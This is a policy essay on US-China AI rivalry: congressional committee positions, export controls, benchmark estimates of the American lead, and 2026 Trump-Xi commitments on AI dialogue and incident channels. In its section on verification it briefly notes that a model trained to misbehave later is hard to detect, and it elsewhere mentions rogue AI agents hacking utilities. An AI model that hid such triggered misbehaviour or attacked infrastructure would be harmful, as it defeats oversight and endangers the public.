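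The Chinese government is racing to make its own chips. Chan described a "Manhattan Project-like program" for self-sufficiency and said that American export controls had accelerated it. Before 2023 Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market, but by 2025 Chinese chips had nearly 41%. Chan expects the controls to slow Chinese AI for now and perhaps to speed up Chinese chipmaking later. The committee thinks controls hold back Chinese chipmaking, and it points to lithography, where the ban on the most advanced machines still keeps China from making the most advanced chips at scale. Both may be right, since an industry can improve quickly and remain behind. But the committee's figure for Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, was old. It cited an American estimate of at most 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, while Chan reported that Huawei was expected to make 750,000 of its latest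 model in 2026.

In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed an American Manhattan Project for AGI, and the journalist Garrison Lovely attacked the proposal. The Commission is an advisory body separate from the House committee, and its commissioners are not members of Congress. The House committee has not proposed such a project. In its DeepSeek report, it asked only that security agencies track China's progress towards AGI.

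### Measuring the American lead

The committee's *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025) opened with a remark by an unnamed American AI executive, who said that some in the industry claimed an 18-month lead but that "it's closer to three months". It gave no method for this estimate. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks, or standard tests of AI models, into one index to measure how far Chinese models trail American ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran its own tests on DeepSeek's V4 Pro. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reported the general view of Western experts. The newest figure is from *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), which linked a possible widening of the gap to export controls and a crackdown on distillation, among other pressures.

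| Date | Source | American lead | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | House Select Committee on China | About 3 months | An unnamed executive's remark |
| 2023 to December 2025 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Index of benchmarks |
| April 2026 | CAISI | About 8 months | Government tests of one Chinese model |
| September 2026 | Volz and Metz | Around 6 months | General expert estimate |
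| November 2026 | Ahmed | Up to 9 months | Possible widening of the gap |

Mahmood also told the committee in April 2026 that the gap was about seven months, so the committee's "three months" now looks too low, or at least inconsistent with every later estimate in the table.

Part of the disagreement over how far Chinese models lag comes from when the lag is measured. On Epoch AI's index, the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that Google released in March 2025 scored 144.0, and a Qwen model from Alibaba passed it four months later with 145.3. But DeepSeek's V3.2, released in December, scored 144.6, below the 146.8 that OpenAI's o3 had scored in April. The lag will look short just after a strong Chinese release and then grow until the next one. The margins of error on these scores also overlap, so a lag quoted to the month is less precise than it looks.

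The choice of test matters even more. SPAR (2026), a research programme, found that the measured gap varied nearly fivefold depending on the metric. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding, which covers the parts of a website that users see. The release prompted Axios' headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But a later government evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found that the model performed significantly below the best recent models on cyberattack skills. Both results are valid, but each measures a particular skill rather than AI as a whole.

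Some estimates use percentages instead of months. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was around 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state newspaper China Daily. A small gap in scores can mean a large difference in error rates. If an American model answers 97% of questions correctly and a Chinese one answers 94%, the Chinese model makes twice as many mistakes.

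The monthly figures show that American developers have reached each new level of tested ability first, and that Chinese developers have usually followed within a year. The figures cover only released models, not those that companies are keeping back. They also don't show why the gap exists or which country makes better use of AI. Chan pointed out that developers now download Chinese models more than American ones from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and that the Chinese company Unitree reported building over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

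### Whether a lead lasts

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, published in the law and national security publication Lawfare, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that a lead in AI is worth having but is no different in kind from a lead in any other competitive industry. They point out that the space race had a clear endpoint, reaching the Moon, and that AI has none. A leader's progress also helps its rivals. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released its first reasoning model in September 2024, but the release proved that the approach worked. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Customers can also easily switch to a cheaper model.

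Arbel and Tokson concede that some technological leads have lasted for decades, citing stealth aircraft and the most advanced lithography machines, which depend on huge investment and on manufacturing skills that are hard to copy. This concession helps the committee more than they acknowledge, because chipmaking equipment is what the committee most wants to keep from China. Still, it supports controls on that equipment better than it supports the expectation that a lead in models will last.

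They also answer Alperovitch's claim that the first country whose AI improves itself may gain a lead nobody can close. They say this would require exponential improvement, and technologies usually show diminishing returns. They expect hardware and electricity to become the limits, and think China may do better on those. They overstate the point about electricity, writing that China added more generating capacity in 2024 than the whole US grid has. Chan told the committee that adding that much took China four years.

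The importance of a delay depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose, for example, that China follows the same path as the United States, seven months behind. If AI capability doubles every seven months, China has half as much as the United States. If self-improvement makes capability double every month, China has 1/128 as much. Either ratio lasts as long as the doubling continues. If returns diminish instead, the gap in capability closes as American progress slows. The delay is seven months in every case, so benchmark estimates of the delay cannot settle whether Alperovitch is right.

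Arbel and Tokson think even a very large advantage would not end the contest by itself. To win permanently, they argue, the United States would have to disable China's AI industry or force China into submission, and politicians who want that should say so openly. This is a fair challenge to Moolenaar, but a temporary lead could still matter a great deal if a war over Taiwan broke out while it lasted.

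### Who gains from talk of a race

Technology companies have promoted the idea of an AI race with China for almost a decade. Transformer recounts that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officers of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of public dollars to compete with it. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a campaign against a California bill on safety testing, warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI later invoked China in every proposal it made for Trump's AI plan, including one to loosen copyright restrictions on training data.

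Transformer also has a stake in this argument, which it discloses. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, works on catastrophic risks. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving funded two of the research organisations that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on AI and China. People worried about AI safety therefore helped build the race framing that many of them now criticise.

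Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, makes a narrower criticism in Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties*. He accepts that "the competition itself is real", but says the narrative is "used to unlock" other policies that Congress should judge on their merits, such as overriding state AI laws or building infrastructure faster. Members of Congress often use it this way. Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, has used the race to argue for more coal, and Meeks, the Democrat who may soon chair the Foreign Affairs Committee, has used it to attack Trump's chip sales to China. Khawam also includes export controls, the committee's main policy, among the policies the narrative is used to unlock. Since export controls are related to competition with China, his remark is a reason to examine them but not to dismiss them.

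The committee's long fight with Nvidia makes it hard to portray it as serving the industry. Nvidia calls export controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. The committee opposes even the licensed sale of older H200 chips. It argues that Chinese companies use them to keep their best models competitive, and that making them takes scarce memory and factory capacity away from chips for American customers.

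On 1 December 2026 the leaders of the House Select Committee on China and the Foreign Affairs Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, under oath for nearly 12 hours. Huang said "I do not recall" 138 times (Ruwitch 2026, *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times*). In a select committee statement that day, Moolenaar called Huang "very naive" about China but reported some progress, saying Huang had stopped calling chip smuggling "fake news" and had begun to moderate his opposition to legislation against it. Moolenaar wanted Congress to add export controls to the annual defence bill before the end of the month.

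Three days later Moolenaar and Brian Mast, the Foreign Affairs chairman, published the transcript. The House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) accused Huang of "willful blindness" and highlighted an answer in which, by the chairmen's account, he said he would sell chips to a company involved in genocide if the sale were legal. That is damaging, but it isn't evidence about whether H200 sales weaken the United States.

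Other companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, would benefit if the committee succeeded in cutting off Chinese competitors' access to American chips and model outputs. Companies are lobbying both for and against chip restrictions, so exposing their motives cannot show which side is right.

### The charge of hawkishness

Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist who has worked at the State Department, told ChinaFile in 2024 that the committee had "supercharged" efforts in Congress and the states to pass measures on China. She thought this hardline approach overlooked the need to talk to Beijing, for example to avoid a conflict over Taiwan or stop the flow of chemicals used in synthetic opioids. Gallagher, the first chairman, believed too much talking was part of the problem. He argued that Americans had to recognise a cold war to find the resources to prevent a hot one. ChinaFile also noted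 that US policy had begun to harden years before the committee existed, mainly in response to Xi.

Nathan Blade-Smith, a graduate student at Columbia University, was due to join an academic exchange with China, but Columbia ended it at the committee's demand. The committee alleged that the trip's funding partner had links to the Communist Party. In *Democrats Have a Chance to Offer a Smarter China Policy*, published in the left-wing magazine The Nation, Blade-Smith (2026) accuses the committee of enforcing a "neo-McCarthyite political orthodoxy". He writes that it called Chinese students a "Trojan horse" and pressured Purdue University to stop admitting graduate students from China.

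Blade-Smith argues that a committee that cannot legislate can still get a university to cancel a programme, without any published rule that the university could follow or contest. He says little about whether the allegations against the funder were true. He wants clear federal guidelines on academic and commercial work with China, to deal with real security concerns without leaving each case to political pressure.

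The argument became heated at a hearing on Chinese espionage on 25 June 2026. One witness was Michael Lucci, founder of the Texas nonprofit State Armor. In April, Lucci had posted about two Chinese Americans, one of whom the authorities had linked to an alleged attempt to bomb an air force base in Florida. He then claimed that about 1.5 million people had been "essentially born in Saipan", a US territory in the Pacific, and raised in China. He wrote, "Denaturalise them all", according to *US lawmaker defends calling witness 'racist'* (Seth, 2026).

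When Khanna asked Lucci whether he stood by this, Lucci said it was "worth considering" for people with "practically zero nexus" to the United States apart from their birthplace. The exchange appears in the House Select Committee on China Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing* (2026). Khanna called Lucci racist and defended the charge days later, saying that nobody born in the United States can be denaturalised. Lucci was a witness and did not speak for the committee, but he proposed punishing a very large group for the alleged crimes of two people.

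Committee members say their target is the Communist Party, not the Chinese people, and several Democrats pressed that distinction at the hearing. David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told them that the party tries to use ethnic Chinese people for the access they may have, but this doesn't make them all spies. He added that people who were not Chinese had also spied for Beijing, including some from the CIA, where he once worked.

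Moolenaar has made the distinction between the party and the Chinese people harder to maintain. In his statement about Huang, he said that China's security laws "force every Chinese national to comply" with the party's demands. By that standard, any Chinese student or engineer is a potential agent, whatever they believe. A legal duty to cooperate is a reason for care in sensitive laboratories, but it isn't evidence that anyone has asked a particular student to spy. In the same statement, Moolenaar criticised Huang for professing ignorance of the party's persecution of the Uyghurs, who are themselves Chinese citizens.

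The committee's defenders also point to its bipartisan record. *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (House Select Committee on China, 2025) announced that the two had jointly made their first demand for Nvidia's records. But ChinaFile reported that some Democrats nearly revolted when Gallagher wanted to recommend ending normal trade relations with China, though enough of them eventually supported it. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, cast the only vote against the committee's 2023 recommendations on arming Taiwan. He complained that Republicans on the committee were so eager to confront Beijing that they forgot about American competitiveness, and had not voted for the law that put $50 billion into chipmaking. Blade-Smith considers the bipartisanship part of the problem because it gave the committee political cover. Support from both parties does show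 that the committee's views are common in Congress, but both parties could be wrong.

A hawkish approach to researchers could undermine the committee's own aim on AI. Chan said that as many as half of the researchers at a leading AI conference in 2022 were Chinese. Gisela Perez Kusakawa, who directs the Asian American Scholar Forum, called the competition with China "a competition for talent" and warned that overly broad investigations drive researchers away. Some researchers whom American universities turn away will presumably build AI in China instead.

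## Whether race rhetoric blocks safety agreements: the evidence of 2026

Many critics of the race framing expect it to stop Washington and Beijing from agreeing on AI safety. Three meetings between Trump and Xi in 2026 partly tested that prediction, since AI came up at each one. The two governments agreed to hold talks and to warn each other about serious incidents, but neither has announced a limit on the systems it builds.

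### Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen

Before 2026, American and Chinese officials had held one formal dialogue on AI risks, in May 2024. Later that year the two governments agreed that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They then held no formal talks on AI risks for two years, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter aisafetychina.

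Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. During the visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would set up a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. China's foreign ministry then announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit lists aircraft, beef and poultry but doesn't mention AI.

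Bessent thought the talks could start within four to eight weeks, but they seem to have taken longer. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during a recent round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

*China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives more detail from Xi's visit to Washington that week. It lists an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, which the ministry did not link to AI. The Chinese list still uses the term "AI", although the White House said the leaders would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred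 term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

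Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The committee had been asking for limits on such rentals. Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the meeting, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

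Trump nevertheless told NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent described a second understanding, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

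The official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* by 杨 and 王 (2026), includes neither point. In it, Xi calls for better communication, protection against AI safety risks and human control of AI. Xi may well have agreed to more, but the source for the two most specific commitments from Shenzhen is American television interviews. Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week later, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.

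| Commitment | American account | Chinese account | Put into practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue (May and September) | Yes | Yes | One session, during trade talks |
| Channel for AI incidents (September) | Yes | Yes | No public sign that it is working |
| "Minimum guardrails" (November) | Trump's interview | Not mentioned | Undefined |
| Humans in military decisions (November) | Bessent's interview | Only a general call for human control | Unexplained |

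None of these commitments appears to be legally binding, and the published accounts describe no inspections or penalties. The next session of the dialogue was due in November, but neither the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's remarks afterwards mentions that it took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### What the talks say about rhetoric

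American politicians did not soften their language to make the talks possible. The committee published its accusations of theft and smuggling a month before the Beijing summit. In June, Brian Mast, the Foreign Affairs chairman, called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain" of the AI contest (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn*, 2026). In September, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins". The talks went ahead anyway, so race rhetoric doesn't prevent all cooperation.

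Race rhetoric may still limit what the two governments are willing to agree to. Nobody can know whether Trump and Xi would have gone further in 2026 without the speeches. The measures they chose also required little sacrifice. In the two-country example, a government can set up a hotline and keep racing, so it needs almost no trust in the other to agree. Distrust would matter much more for a mutual pause, which does not appear in any published account of the summits.

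The critics' best evidence is Trump's statement at the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. This is close to the critics' prediction that a president would pass up a safety measure to stay ahead. But it shows the effect of wanting to win, which is not quite the same as the effect of race rhetoric. Trump also dislikes strict AI regulation in general and might have refused even without a Chinese rival.

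Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that the US and Chinese governments both want to avoid a catastrophe. But she said they have also declared how much AI matters to global competition, which makes strong joint action very difficult.

The test was also mild. Trump was unusually warm towards Xi in September, and Chinese officials may have cared more about his tone than about what members of Congress said. They might have reacted differently if Trump had used the committee's language.

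### Accusations and Chinese willingness to deal

Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA Group, criticized an Anthropic policy memo that called for tighter chip controls. According to the news site Domino Theory, he wrote that describing China's progress as the product of "illicit extraction, loopholes, and authoritarian ambition" would make technical safety talks harder. Triolo was writing about Anthropic, but the committee's April report describes China's progress in almost exactly this way.

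Some Chinese experts share the concern. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argued before the Beijing summit that the "AI race" narrative increases mistrust and weakens incentives for safety. She also warned that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, a mistake that is presumably more likely if it sees the other country as an enemy. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University said each country may make both less secure by seeking safety through technological advantage.

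However, neither expert wanted to wait for the rhetoric to soften. Xiao called a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and recommended narrow steps, including communication about AI incidents, which the two governments adopted four months later. Cai proposed exchanging incident reports and methods for evaluating models, on the condition that China would not accept risk assessments or compliance rules "defined unilaterally by the US". Softer rhetoric would not resolve this objection, because it concerns American control over the terms.

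Chinese officials have also kept asking for talks. Before the May summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, called for a "race to the top" on safety. After the September summit, a foreign ministry spokesperson said China was willing to continue talks, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In October, the state newspaper China Daily argued in *Imperative to keep door open for dialogue* (2026) that the two countries must discuss safety even while they disagree on important points. Governments often say they favour dialogue, so these statements are weak evidence that Beijing would accept real limits, but they do suggest that the accusations have not made Chinese officials unwilling to talk.

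Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who led AI policy towards China on President Biden's National Security Council, argues that Beijing treats safety talks as a way to obtain technology and close the gap with the United States. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he writes that the Americans sent technical experts to the 2024 dialogue, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. This is an American account, but if it is accurate, Chinese negotiators cared more about American policy than American rhetoric.

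Accusations that China steals AI might do more damage to the prospects of an agreement in Washington than in Beijing. An American politician who has spent years hearing them may find an agreement hard to defend, even if Beijing is willing to sign it. When Semafor asked senators about the planned talks in May, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, said he would be "very wary" because China might use them to steal intellectual property. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported the talks, and Andy Kim, a former member of the House committee, was open to them.

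### Chip controls as leverage

McGuire would limit talks to safety and tighten export controls at the same time, an approach he calls "maximum pressure". He estimates that China is eight months behind, and thinks it has little reason to accept limits while it expects to catch up. Closing loopholes in the controls, he thinks, could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months. Beijing might then see American AI as a serious threat and welcome a deal that constrained both countries. He argues that it would also be more likely to comply because it would fear being caught and punished.

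Bessent made a similar point in May, saying the two countries would not be having the same discussions if China were far ahead. Anthropic added in its memo that a narrow gap pushes companies in both countries to release models with less testing, much as Beall had argued to the committee.

McGuire's historical example weakens his case. He writes that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing of substance on nuclear weapons until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and signed two agreements within nine months of it. The United States had a large nuclear lead before the crisis, but by his account it took the fright of the crisis to produce a deal. McGuire reasonably considers it irresponsible to wait for an AI version of the crisis, but he has no example of pressure working without one.

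He also says little about why America would limit itself once it was two years ahead. Trump was already reluctant in September, when the lead was much smaller. A wider gap would also make equal terms harder to reach, and as Salib points out, China won't accept a permanent second place.

Domino Theory reports that Sebastian Mallaby, also of the Council on Foreign Relations, has proposed the opposite trade, in which Washington would loosen chip controls in return for an AI safety pact. Mallaby calls the controls "an act of aggression" and notes that they did not stop China from building powerful AI, so he sees no reason to treat them as untouchable.

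McGuire says Chinese companies and leaders have repeatedly called the controls the greatest constraint on their AI development. He means this as a reason to keep the controls, but it also suggests that Beijing would offer more to have them relaxed than it would if they achieved little. The harder problem for Mallaby is that China could break a safety promise after the chips arrived, and the United States could not take the chips back. Washington could reduce that risk by approving sales in stages, as inspectors confirmed each step.

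Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China wants to build its own chips, so offering more of them is unlikely to secure a serious commitment. Newer chips might, but they would also do more to help China catch up.

The Shenzhen meeting gives each argument some support. Tightening the rules three days earlier did not stop Xi from meeting Trump or calling for cooperation on AI safety, which weakens the claim that controls make talks impossible. The tightening also produced no visible Chinese concession, but three days is far too short for McGuire's strategy to work, since he expects pressure to change Beijing's mind only after the gap has grown.

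### Verifying a limit

McGuire also asserts that any agreement with China would be "impossible to verify". Later he says that Beijing would fear detection if the United States had much better AI. He may mean that a larger lead would let the United States verify China's compliance, but China would still need some way to check American laboratories.

Inspectors would have the most trouble checking a promise to keep humans involved in military decisions. Someone examining a weapon in peacetime can't be sure that its software will wait for human approval in a war, and an engineer could change the software after the inspection. "Involved" is also vague, since an officer who approves a long list of machine-chosen targets in a few minutes is involved without deciding very much.

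The 2024 nuclear understanding has the same weakness. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He would add agreed red lines and detailed procedures for assessing and controlling risks. These would clarify what counts as a violation, but each government would still be unable to verify much of the other's conduct.

The incident channel also depends on both governments being honest. One that had lost control of a system might keep quiet out of embarrassment or to protect a secret programme, and the other might find out only when the damage spread.

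A limit on training large models would give inspectors more to look at. Training a leading model usually takes a great many advanced chips, housed in data centres that use a lot of electricity. Inspectors could count the chips and compare the totals with sales records. The location reporting that the committee wants in order to catch smugglers could also help find undeclared data centres.

But a chip's location doesn't show what it is computing. Inspectors would need access to the operator's records or tamper-resistant monitoring on the chips, and both countries would worry about exposing commercial and military secrets. Chinese-made chips would need the same monitoring as Nvidia's. The committee's smuggling cases also show how easily smugglers can keep a chip out of the official records, sometimes just by relabeling it. A ban on recursive self-improvement, which Khanna wants in his treaty,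 would be even harder to check, because AI agents doing research may use the same chips in much the same way as AI agents working for customers.

Inspections would also have to happen more than once a year. McGuire says AI models are doubling in capability every four months. At that pace, a laboratory that secretly kept working for eight months while its rival honoured a pause would have models four times as capable as they were when the pause began.

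Open-weight models are easier to test because either government can download them without the other's permission. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described would help the two governments compare results. The exchange would not cover models that companies keep to themselves. Even full access might not be enough, because a model trained to misbehave later is very hard to identify, as Clark told the committee in 2025.

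### The response in Congress

The week before Xi came to Washington, Gregory Meeks, Ami Bera, Sara Jacobs and 26 other House Democrats asked the administration for sustained talks with China. In their letter of 18 September to Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, they wrote that the two countries had "no reliable means" of informing each other about AI risks. House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) sets out four aims:

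- shared safety standards and red lines
- a standing crisis channel, which would also carry reports of unusual events
- action against the spread of advanced AI capabilities to third parties
- dialogue between American and Chinese researchers

Trump and Xi agreed to an incident channel a week later, though the letter may have had nothing to do with it. Bessent had already made the spread of models to non-state actors a subject for the talks in May. The two governments have not announced shared red lines, which would be the hardest of the four to negotiate.

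The letter asked for much less than Khanna's treaty, and Khanna is not among the listed signatories. The letter may still be the better guide to what House Democrats do next, because Meeks is likely to chair the Foreign Affairs Committee.

James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat who works on technology policy, called for a "permanent, serious" dialogue with China just after the midterm elections. *'Permanent, serious' dialogue needed with China on AI* (DiMolfetta and Robles, 2026) quotes his argument that the Communist Party doesn't want "rogue AI agents" hacking its water authorities any more than Americans want them hacking theirs. Like Khanna's December proposal on protecting the internet, such a dialogue doesn't require either country to stop competing.

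Another argument for safety talks could appeal to China hawks. Former American officials argued in July that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Chinese officials could learn about American weaknesses in the same way.

Khanna and the select committee's other Democrats had made their own appeal to Trump before the September summit. Moolenaar's position on the agreements is less clear. In November he spoke on CBS's *Face the Nation* about decreasing risk, but he was discussing nuclear weapons, so his remarks don't show whether he supports the AI talks.
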